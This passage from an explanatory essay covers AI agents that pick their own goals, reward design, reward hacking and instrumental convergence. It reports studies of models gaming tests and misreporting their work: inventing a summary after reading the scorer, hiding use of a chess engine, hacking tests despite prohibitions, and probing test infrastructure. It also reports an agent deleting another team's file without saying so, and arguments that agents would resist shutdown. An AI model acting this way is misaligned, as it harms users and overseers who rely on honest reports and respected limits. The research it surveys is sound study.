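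Deepak Pathak and colleagues found a partial fix in 2017. Their agent predicted a compressed description of the view instead of the raw pixels. The description came from a network trained to compare the views before and after a move and work out which move the agent had made. Static unrelated to the agent's moves doesn't help with that task, so the description tends to leave it out. In a level of the video game Doom, the agent still found its target when static filled 40% of the image. But in 2018 Yuri Burda, Pathak and others put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, presumably because the agent's own actions now changed the picture.

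Schmidhuber had already suggested another remedy in 1991, rewarding an agent for improving its predictions rather than for making errors. The agent then gets no reward for the static, because its error there stays at 25, but gets 20 points for the corridor when its error falls from 40 to 20.

An agent that keeps watching a screen of static is maximising the reward its designers specified. They wanted it to explore, so they rewarded prediction error, which usually leads to exploration but not in front of such a screen. Although the reward comes from inside the agent, this is the same kind of mistake as rewarding a robot vacuum for the dust its sensor registers.

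### How an agent sets goals for itself

With curiosity rewards like these, the agent learns to do whatever earns reward, without a goal that it could reach or miss. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that choose their own goals, called "autotelic" from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

In their framework a goal is a pair $(z_g, R_g)$. The first part, $z_g$, is a description of the goal in numbers, and the second, $R_g$, is a function that scores progress towards it. For a robot arm that moves a block around a table, $z_g$ could be a target position, and $R_g$ could give 1 point if the block ends up within 2 centimetres of it and 0 otherwise. The arm then learns in a loop:

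1. It observes where the block is.
2. A goal sampler picks a target, say the far left corner.
3. The policy, which takes the target as an input along with the camera image, moves the arm. Suppose it fumbles and the block ends up near the middle.
4. The program stores the attempt and relabels it, as if the middle had been the target all along. As an attempt at the corner it failed, but it is a perfectly good example of how to move a block to the middle.
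5. The agent's own scoring function computes the reward for the attempt under each label.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, and the results also update the goal sampler, so that the next target suits what the arm can now do.

An agent could in principle learn four things about its goals: how to describe them, which descriptions count as valid goals, which goal to pick next, and how to score success. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it only picks its goals. In most of the work they review, engineers supply the range of goals and the scoring function. For example, they might make any position on a table a valid target and measure success by distance from it. Even agents that pick at random can be called autotelic, such as those in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022), which draw their goals from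 a fixed list.

Whether an agent counts as autotelic, or setting its own goals, can depend on how we describe it. Agent57, a game-playing program, has a component that decides at the start of each game how to weight the game's score against curiosity. Its makers presented this as a technical adjustment and did not mention goals. Colas and colleagues point out that if we treat the mixture as a goal and count the component as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. A rule against systems that set their own goals would face the same ambiguity.

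An agent called IMAGINE describes its goals in words and recombines them, so after practising on red plants and blue animals it can set itself the goal of growing a blue plant, which it has never seen. Another family of methods learns the scoring function too. The agent practises a set of numbered skills while a second network predicts, from where the agent ends up, which skill it was using. The agent earns reward when the prediction is right, so its skills come to lead to different places. People decided that the agent should learn skills that are easy to tell apart, but not where each skill should lead.

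### A worked example of goal choice

The goal sampler needs some criterion for picking goals, and a popular one is learning progress, the recent change in how often the agent succeeds. Take an arm with three goals. It can push a block (A), press a button (B) or lift a weight that is too heavy for it (C). Its success rate has recently risen from 0.10 to 0.30 on A and from 0.90 to 0.91 on B, and it has stayed at 0 on C. The absolute learning progress is

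$$|0.30-0.10| = 0.20, \qquad |0.91-0.90| = 0.01, \qquad |0-0| = 0.$$

If the sampler picks goals in proportion to these numbers, the probability of A is $0.20/0.21$, or about 95%. B gets about 5% and C gets nothing. The arm therefore mostly practises the skill it is improving at, rather than those it has already learned or can't do at all. Because progress is an absolute value, the arm also returns to skills it is losing. If success on B dropped from 0.91 to 0.61, B's progress would be 0.30 and the sampler would pick B most often.

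Now suppose the designers replace learning progress with novelty, weighting each goal by one divided by the number of times the arm has tried it. If the arm has tried A 50 times, B 100 times and C 10 times, the weights are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, which add up to 0.13.

| Goal | Success rate, before and now | Tries so far | Chance of being picked for learning progress | Chance of being picked for novelty |
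|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: push the block | 0.10, 0.30 | 50 | 95% | 15% |
| B: press the button | 0.90, 0.91 | 100 | 5% | 8% |
| C: lift the heavy weight | 0, 0 | 10 | 0% | 77% |

Changing one line of code makes the arm spend most of its time on goal C, lifting a weight it can't lift, even though the arm, its history and its three goals stay the same. The novelty criterion would eventually stop favouring C as the attempts add up. In both versions the arm picks its own goals but the designers' criterion decides which ones it favours, so the example is a computable case of the regress about standards.

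Learning progress is popular partly because it handles chance better. Some designers favour goals of intermediate difficulty, but a goal that depends on a coin toss always looks moderately difficult, because the agent succeeds half the time however long it practises. This is the same problem as the screen of static. The true learning progress on a coin toss is zero, but the agent has to estimate it. If it compares 20 old attempts with 20 new ones, the two success rates will differ by about 0.13 on average through luck alone, far more than the 0.01 of real progress on B. With thousands of goals and only a few attempts at each, bad estimates could swamp the good ones.

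### Why a designer might give an agent a different objective

It may seem that an agent serves its designer best when its reward is exactly what the designer wants. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argued in 2009 that this is often false. They separated the designer's score $F$, which rates everything that happened over the agent's life, from the internal reward $R$ that the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that leads to the best score:

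$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } R\right],$$

where $h$ is the agent's history. In one of their simulations, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it could not eat while thirsty. The designer's score counted only the time that the agent was not hungry. But the best internal rewards they found also penalised thirst, which the score ignored.

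In 2010 Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis traced the benefit to the agent's limitations. An agent that could plan perfectly would gain nothing from a different reward, but one that can look only a few steps ahead may gain a lot.

A small example shows why. A robot stands on a long track beside a bush that yields 1 unit of food per step. Five steps to the right, a tree yields 10 units per step. The designer wants the robot to collect as much food as possible in 100 steps, but it can plan only two steps ahead. If its reward is food, it expects 2 units from staying at the bush and none from walking, so it stays and collects 100. If it also gets a bonus of 2 points for each square it has not visited before, two steps of walking earn 4 points, more than the 2 it would get at the bush. It walks five steps to the tree, where eating earns more than walking on, so it stays for the remaining 95 steps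 and collects 950 units of food. A robot that could plan six steps ahead would have gone to the tree without the bonus.

So a gap between an agent's reward and its designers' objective doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. The designers may have created it because it helps them. But whether it helps depends on the conditions the agent meets, which the designers have to predict. In this example, any bonus between 1 and 10 works, and a larger one sends the robot past the tree. If the tree yielded only 1.5 units per step, it would still be worth walking to, but a robot with a bonus of 2 would pass it and continue down the empty track, collecting nothing.

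### Language models that choose what to practise

People can state far more goals in words than there are positions on a table, and most of those goals are useless for practice. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *MAGELLAN* by having a language model predict its own learning progress. They built a text game called Little-Zoo in which an agent grasps objects, grows plants with water, feeds the plants to herbivores and feeds the herbivores to carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene. Of the 25,000 goals they used, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene with no water, and only 0.1% involved carnivores.

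Practising every goal often enough to measure progress would take too long, so MAGELLAN feeds the text of a goal into a language model and uses a small added network to estimate the agent's chance of success. This estimator is trained on recent attempts. It gives similar goals similar estimates, so an attempt to grow one plant also helps estimate the chance of growing others. The program keeps old copies of the estimator and calculates learning progress as the difference between the current estimate and an old one. It then picks some goals at random and the rest in proportion to that difference. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%. At 20%, the three-goal arm in the example would make about 83% of its attempts at A, 10% at B and 7% at C.

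Of the methods that had no human help in grouping the goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category after 500,000 attempts. Its predictions of success on unseen goals had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and so could only predict failure on new ones. The language model had 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Gaven and colleagues warn against applying their findings to learning in the real world. People fixed the list of goals and the test of success, and decided that the system should favour learning progress.

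*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no preset list of tasks. One language model alternates between proposing programming puzzles and solving them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles numbers, the input 3 and the output 6. The solver sees part of the puzzle and must predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write the program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answers. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

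The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the solver's average success over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A puzzle scores zero if the solver always or never gets it right. Among the other puzzles, the hardest score highest, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the solver gets right once scores 0.875, and one that it gets right four times scores 0.5.

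The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The previous best was 48.6, from a model trained on 57,000 examples selected by people. But learning to choose puzzles accounted for little of the gain in a separate test on a general-purpose model. Training both roles raised that model's average from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4. In the solver-only version, the model still proposed the puzzles but earned no reward for good ones.

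The model generates every puzzle, but people chose the three puzzle types, the proposer's reward formula and the Python interpreter that checks correctness. Under this reward, the model would still propose Python puzzles even if it could propose anything. People also blocked programs that use certain sensitive packages.

### Choosing goals without a written criterion

Designers wrote the criterion for choosing goals in MAGELLAN and Absolute Zero. When someone asks a chatbot to pick a goal, there is no such criterion, and the choice depends on whatever tendencies its training produced. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people. In each of 144 rounds, players freely chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, which took two or four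 ingredients in the right order. They then took a surprise test on all six potions. Each model played 50 times.

People spread their choices widely. Entropy, the study's measure of this spread, is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. People averaged 1.67, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both averaged 0.12. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and repeated it. It brewed its chosen potion correctly in 87% of the free rounds, compared with 40% for people, but scored only 22% on the surprise test, compared with 64% for people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its choices more like people did, with an entropy of 1.51, and scored 99% on the test.

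Molinaro and colleagues interpret GPT-5's pattern as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. That seems a little harsh, since nobody had announced the test and a player who only wants to brew potions correctly should do what GPT-5 did. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step made it even more repetitive. Claude's pattern is odder, because its favourite potion in all 50 games was the first on the list, and it kept choosing that potion although it got the recipe right in only 7% of rounds. Pursuing success, novelty or learning progress would not explain that. Claude did much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

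All five models date from 2025, so current ones may choose differently, although the researchers reached the same conclusions with a later model, GPT-5.4, that played the on-screen version. People fixed the six options and the rules, but neither Claude nor its developers decided that it should prefer the top of a list. Claude acquired this standard for choosing in training, and it took an experiment to find it.

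### How the four readings apply

The four meanings of "sets its own objective" give different answers for these systems.

| Reading | MAGELLAN | Absolute Zero | Chatbots in the potion game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | No, people supplied the 25,000 goals | Mostly, since the model writes the puzzles | No, people supplied the six potions |
| **Selection** | Yes | Yes, by inventing a puzzle | Yes |
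| **Revision** | Between attempts | Between puzzles | Every round, though GPT-5 and Claude rarely switched |
| **Endorsement** | Nothing in the design corresponds to it | Nothing in the design corresponds to it | The experiment did not test it |

All three systems satisfy the selection reading, which is the closest to Schmidt's warning. Absolute Zero also comes close to satisfying the origin reading, but only for its puzzles, because people wrote the reward that makes one puzzle better than another. None of the three can change the standard it uses to choose goals. MAGELLAN can drop the goal of growing lions, for example, but it can't stop using learning progress to decide which goals to pursue.

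MAGELLAN drops goals because its designers want it to. The agent can't reach the line of code that sets its criterion for choosing goals, so the question of whether it would resist a change to that criterion doesn't arise.

### Whether choosing goals made the systems less safe

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, who work in this field, warn in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) that an agent that decides what to do with no regard for people's needs or for ethics would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose an agent that chooses its own goals but that people can still teach, by influencing how it represents goals or which ones it samples. This is in some tension with the appeal of autotelic agents, since Colas and colleagues suggest that their most interesting feature may be that their range of behaviour quickly becomes too large for an experimenter to handle. Such agents can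 therefore be expected to behave in surprising ways, though this isn't evidence that they cause harm.

The most direct measurements come from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They used sets of harmful requests, such as the 400 in HarmBench, to test Absolute Zero models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Every model responded safely less often after training. The researchers also repeated the training on two of the smaller models, testing them every 10 steps for 200 steps, and the share of safe responses drifted downwards throughout.

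It is much less clear that choosing the tasks caused the decline. Comparing the model before and after training can't separate the effect of choosing tasks from the effect of further training on programming puzzles, whoever chose them. Another experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that self-chosen tasks aren't necessary for the decline. They let a coding agent collect lessons from its work on a standard set of software problems that people had selected, without changing the model's weights. With those lessons in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write malicious code, down from 99.4%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) likewise reports that language models can lose their safety training after training on harmless reasoning problems. It also found that mixing in as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety was enough to reduce successful attacks to a low rate.

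That last finding bears on the best argument for blaming self-chosen tasks. Shao and colleagues note that people can add safety examples when they assemble the training data, but have less room to do so when an agent generates its own. This is a disadvantage, but designers could avoid it by mixing in safety examples anyway.

These tests also mostly measure misuse, such as helping a user write malware. The safety claim doesn't cover misuse, because the model is doing what the user asked. Shao and colleagues come closer to testing the claim with SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks from an automatic tutor. Before this training, the agent got stuck on a phishing page and never pressed the dangerous button. Afterwards, it was skilled enough to press it. The training had made it better at finishing tasks but not at noticing danger, which could happen with tasks from any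 source.

Zhao and colleagues reported that a version of their system built on Meta's Llama model wrote, while solving a puzzle, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. The statement deserves attention, but they saw this behavior only occasionally and in one family of models, and they did not report that the model acted on it. Without knowing how often the same model writes such things after ordinary training, we can't tell whether choosing its own puzzles contributed.

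In the experiments by Nisioti and colleagues, the measured problem with choosing goals independently was a lack of competence. Two agents had to cooperate on some goals, such as opening a door that needs both of them. When each picked its own goal, they seldom picked the same one and failed to master the full range of goals. When one agent could send the other a message before they chose, they learned to coordinate and did as well as agents given the same goal by a central program.

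A model can also generate its own tasks for safety training. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model invents ethical dilemmas, guided by a human-written document that sets out how it should behave. It then trains on these dilemmas and judges for itself how well it handled them. If its judgement is poor, the training could reinforce the mistakes it was meant to remove.

To test whether choosing goals is itself dangerous, researchers would need to train two copies of a model for equally long on equally difficult tasks, one on tasks it chose and one on tasks people chose, and then compare how they behave. None of these experiments does that. They have so far measured a loss of safety after self-training, and similar losses after training or practice on tasks people chose.

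## Objectives that say something other than what was meant

A system that never sets its own goal can still go wrong by pursuing exactly the target people gave it, if they meant something else. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Collecting power-ups earned points, so the boat went in circles collecting them instead of following the track. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. An imaginary example is a robot vacuum that tips out its dust to collect it again.

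### When a higher score makes things worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the score on a given reward could lower the score on the reward people really care about. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

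where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards. In words, some change of policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values every clean room equally, so the intended score is the number of clean rooms. The engineers might reward the robot only for cleaning the attic, or only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

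| Policy | Intended score | Reward for attic only | Reward for attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only reward is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises from 0 to 1 while the number of clean rooms falls from two to one. With the reward for attic and bedroom, no switch among the eight possible combinations of rooms raises the reward and leaves fewer rooms clean. But that isn't enough to make it a good reward, because the robot can earn the full 2 points and leave the kitchen dirty.

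A small change in how much the owner values each room can make the engineers' score hackable. Suppose the engineers give one point per room, but the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. The two scores are then unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, they are hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more points than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

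So far the robot has followed a fixed plan, but Skalse and colleagues' main result concerns all stochastic policies, which can leave actions to chance. Over that set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same score).

The reward for attic and bedroom shows why chance matters. Consider a robot that always cleans only the kitchen. Its reward is 0 and its intended score is 1. Now consider one that rolls a die, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. Its expected reward is $2/6$, or about 0.33, but its intended score is only $3/6$, or 0.5. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the reward and halves the number of clean rooms. The same trick works for any two non-trivial rewards that rank policies differently, because by adjusting the odds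 we can always build a gamble that one reward ranks above some policy and the other ranks below it. (A longer proof covers policies that make a fresh random choice at every step.)

The theorem still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that rarely act at random. It fails for a finite list of policies, where a non-equivalent unhackable reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the exact condition for this, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. But the finite case offers little reassurance about language models, because they give some probability to a great many next tokens and training can adjust those probabilities by tiny amounts.

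The theorem shows that a reward can be hacked, which does not mean that hacking is likely. Its definition of hackability also counts policies that score badly on the given reward but happen to achieve excellent results, and training is unlikely to find those. As an example, Skalse and colleagues say that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They cite experiments from 2022 in which other researchers deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, under which hacking occurs only when training on a plausible reward produces a policy worse than some baseline, such as typical human driving. By that standard, a self-driving car that gamed its reward a little but still drove better than people would not count as hacking.

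By the theorem, a higher score guarantees a better policy only if the engineers' reward ranks policies exactly as the intended reward does. Otherwise, some change of policy scores better on the engineers' reward but worse on the intended one.

### What an objective leaves out

Skalse and colleagues assume very little about the environment, and their result doesn't show how much worse things could get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a harsher conclusion. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the given objective includes only some of them.

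Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$), and the overall value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents as

$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise $A + B$.

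Suppose that $A$ and $B$ start at 1 while $C$ and $D$ start at 7, so the objective is 2 and the overall value is 16. The system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement until all four attributes equal 5. The objective is now 10 and the overall value is 20, the highest it can be. But the objective can still increase, so the system continues until $A$ and $B$ are about 7.1 and $C$ and $D$ are 0. The objective reaches its maximum of about 14.1, but the overall value has fallen to the same number, which is lower than when the system started. Designers who checked the results early on would have seen the objective and the overall value rise together, and would probably have come to trust the objective.

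Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The reason is simple: if any of it were left, the system could trade it for a little more of something the objective mentions. In this example the damage stops at zero. They also prove that it can go as far down as one likes under these conditions:

- Every attribute draws on a shared, limited resource, so lowering one frees room to raise another.
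- People always prefer more of each attribute, but pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can have this effect.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The system goes on optimising the same objective without limit.

Often one of these conditions fails. For example, a robot vacuum's objective omits the state of the garden, but the garden is safe because the vacuum can't collect more dust by damaging it. The conditions are more likely to hold as a system gains more ways to affect the world, since it could then use up more of what people care about.

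The last condition is the one people control most directly. If they update the objective often enough, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, the overall value rises at every step. This requires a system that doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their ability to change its objective. Another remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, but that is hard when nobody has listed them. So in this model the harm comes from an objective that people chose and then left unchanged, and a rule against systems that set their own objectives would not prevent it.

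### How often current models cheat

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight environments in which a language model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend.

| Environment | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the conversation more often from a rude customer than from a friendly one |
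| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description file was empty |
| Email assistant | Advising the user to ignore a message that recommends a rival email assistant, more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Programming, easy and hard (two environments) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
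| Multiple choice, facts | Picking a wrong answer after hearing that it will score highest |
| Multiple choice, actions | Picking a bad action that earns a high reward over a good one that does not |

Every frontier model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the environments. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

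Some of the environments show a problem more clearly than others. If a model is told that its program will be judged by a set of tests, and writes one that passes, it has arguably done its job. Average rates of cheating were highest in easy programming, factual multiple choice and sales, where the model had tests to pass, points to earn or a quota to reach. The customer-service and email environments give clearer evidence of a problem, because the tasks there don't include getting a good rating or making sure the assistant keeps its place. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their instructions may be ambiguous, but note that in most environments at least one model rarely cheated.

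They also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. It rose far more in the coding environments (301% on average) than in the others (43%). Some of the increase comes from greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder environments to cheat.

Those models date from 2025. The broadest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheated if it interfered with the scoring, met a goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or overstepped a limit on what it was allowed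 to do. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. These estimates are rough, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal, though several have not done so.

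A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A shortcut was available in these tests, so the figures don't show how often agents cheat on everyday tasks.

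### An unintended goal or an unintended means

All these cases can be described without mentioning an unintended goal. The boat pursued the points its makers had assigned, and it got them by circling. On this view, Kaplan is nearly right, because people supplied the goal and the system found a way to reach it that they had forgotten to rule out.

An experiment with chess supports this reading. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learns that it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess against a top chess program. A chess engine was available, and the model used it in all 20 games without disclosing this in its final output. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. So he added a definition saying that the judgements must come from the model's own thinking.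 In five further games it never used the engine, and it lost. Five games are few, but if the model had been bent on winning by any means, it should have used the engine in most of them. (The silence about the engine is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.)

The models' own explanations may be further evidence for the same conclusion. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that scores the work. In 72% of hacking cases, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often frame the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. But a policy that had learned to seek high scores might produce the same rationale.

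Other results are harder to explain as misunderstanding. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Listing the forbidden behaviours and warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated and four cheated more than before. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, agents facing an impossible programming task often hacked the tests even when the prompt forbade it. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest, so in those cases they had not misread the instruction.

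*Your AIs don't do what you want* explains such behaviour by arguing that the system is running a policy that training selected for scoring well with graders, and that the typed task is only a proxy for this. If so, the problem is what the model learned, not a gap in the instruction. But the evidence doesn't force that conclusion. A salesman who breaks a company rule to meet his quota may have no goal beyond the quota and just give the rule too little weight.

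Part of the disagreement is about which objective we compare the behaviour with. We can ask Anscombe's "Why?" question about the boat's behaviour, at least as a way of describing it. The boat turns in order to collect power-ups, and it collects them in order to score points. People gave it the objective of scoring points, so circling is only a means to that objective. But its makers wanted it to win the race, and scoring points this way is a different goal from winning.

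If "goal" means only a final goal, many of these systems may have had no goal except the one people gave them. If it includes any outcome that a system competently steers towards, then the agent that deleted another team's file pursued an unintended goal, even though it deleted the file only to free up space. The safety claim fails under both definitions because it is about outcomes, and the other team lost its file.

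The choice between the readings matters more for the remedy. If cheating is only a means, people can forbid it or close the loophole, and simple changes to the environments in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without making the models worse at the tasks. If the system is pursuing the score itself, it still has a reason to look for another loophole after one is closed. Kouremetis's results partly fit both readings. The strictest prompt removed about three-quarters of the cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test.

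## Subgoals that follow from a given objective

The agent that deleted another team's file to free up space came up with that subgoal itself. Any goal that takes several steps to reach produces subgoals like this, and computer programs have generated them since the 1950s. Researchers disagree much more about whether certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, follow from nearly every objective people might give a machine.

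### How planners produce subgoals

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver in the late 1950s around a method called means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. If it can't take that action yet, making the action possible becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same procedure to it.

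Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries but doesn't know that he needs one, so he has to telephone. Nobody mentioned a phone call at the start, and the parent has no reason to make it if the car starts after all. (Bratman's partial plans get their details in much the same way.)

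### Subgoals in reinforcement learning

A planner works out its subgoals afresh for each problem. A system trained by reinforcement learning can instead store them as skills. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the standard description of such a skill, which they called an option. It has three parts,

$$o = (I, \pi, \beta),$$

where $I$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$. A robot vacuum's option for leaving the bedroom could start anywhere in the bedroom, drive towards the door, and stop with probability 1 in the doorway.

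The agent learns how good an option is in the same way that it learns how good an action is. If the option runs for $k$ steps and ends in state $s'$, the agent moves its estimate $Q(s,o)$ in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o),$$

where $R$ is the discounted reward it collected on the way. One correction therefore covers a whole trip across the room.

This can make a search much shorter. Suppose the kitchen is 30 steps away, through three doorways. A robot that picks one of four directions at every step has $4^{30}$ possible sequences to try, or about a billion billion. If it instead picks between two doorways in each of three rooms, it has eight possible sequences to try.

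In much of the early work, engineers wrote the options by hand, so people still chose the subgoals. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup removed that step in 2017 with the option-critic method. People set the number of options, and the task's reward shapes everything else. Training makes an option more likely to stop wherever the value of continuing it, $Q(s,o)$, is lower than the value of choosing again, $V(s)$. In a grid of four rooms, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the program that doorways mattered.

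In option-critic, the options often shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option takes over the entire task, because neither outcome reduces the agent's reward. Later researchers added a small penalty for switching between options, which makes each option last longer. So the task alone doesn't determine which subgoals an agent learns.

### Subgoals inside sequence models

Unlike option-critic, a language model has no slots built to hold options, but researchers have found intermediate targets inside such models too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, the researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit", the line's eventual last word. When they suppressed that activity,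 the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they replaced it with activity for "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green". The model had chosen the last word first and then chosen the earlier words to lead to it, although its pretraining had only scored it on predicting the next token.

Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues found something closer to options in *Emergent Temporal Abstractions in Autoregressive Models Enable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In simulated tasks with several stages, they trained a second network to steer a model that predicts actions one step at a time by adjusting the model's internal activity. The second network learned a set of internal controllers, each of which set off a long, meaningful sequence of actions and had a learned stopping condition. Reinforcement learning that chose among these controllers solved new tasks with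 rare rewards, while the usual method of training the model's individual outputs failed.

These subgoals are harmless and specific to the task. For example, a system that plans its rhymes doesn't need money. The more worrying argument is about subgoals that would be useful for any task.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its makers took special precautions, because it couldn't win games while off. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking,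 developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Hinton's worry about subgoals is a version of this thesis.

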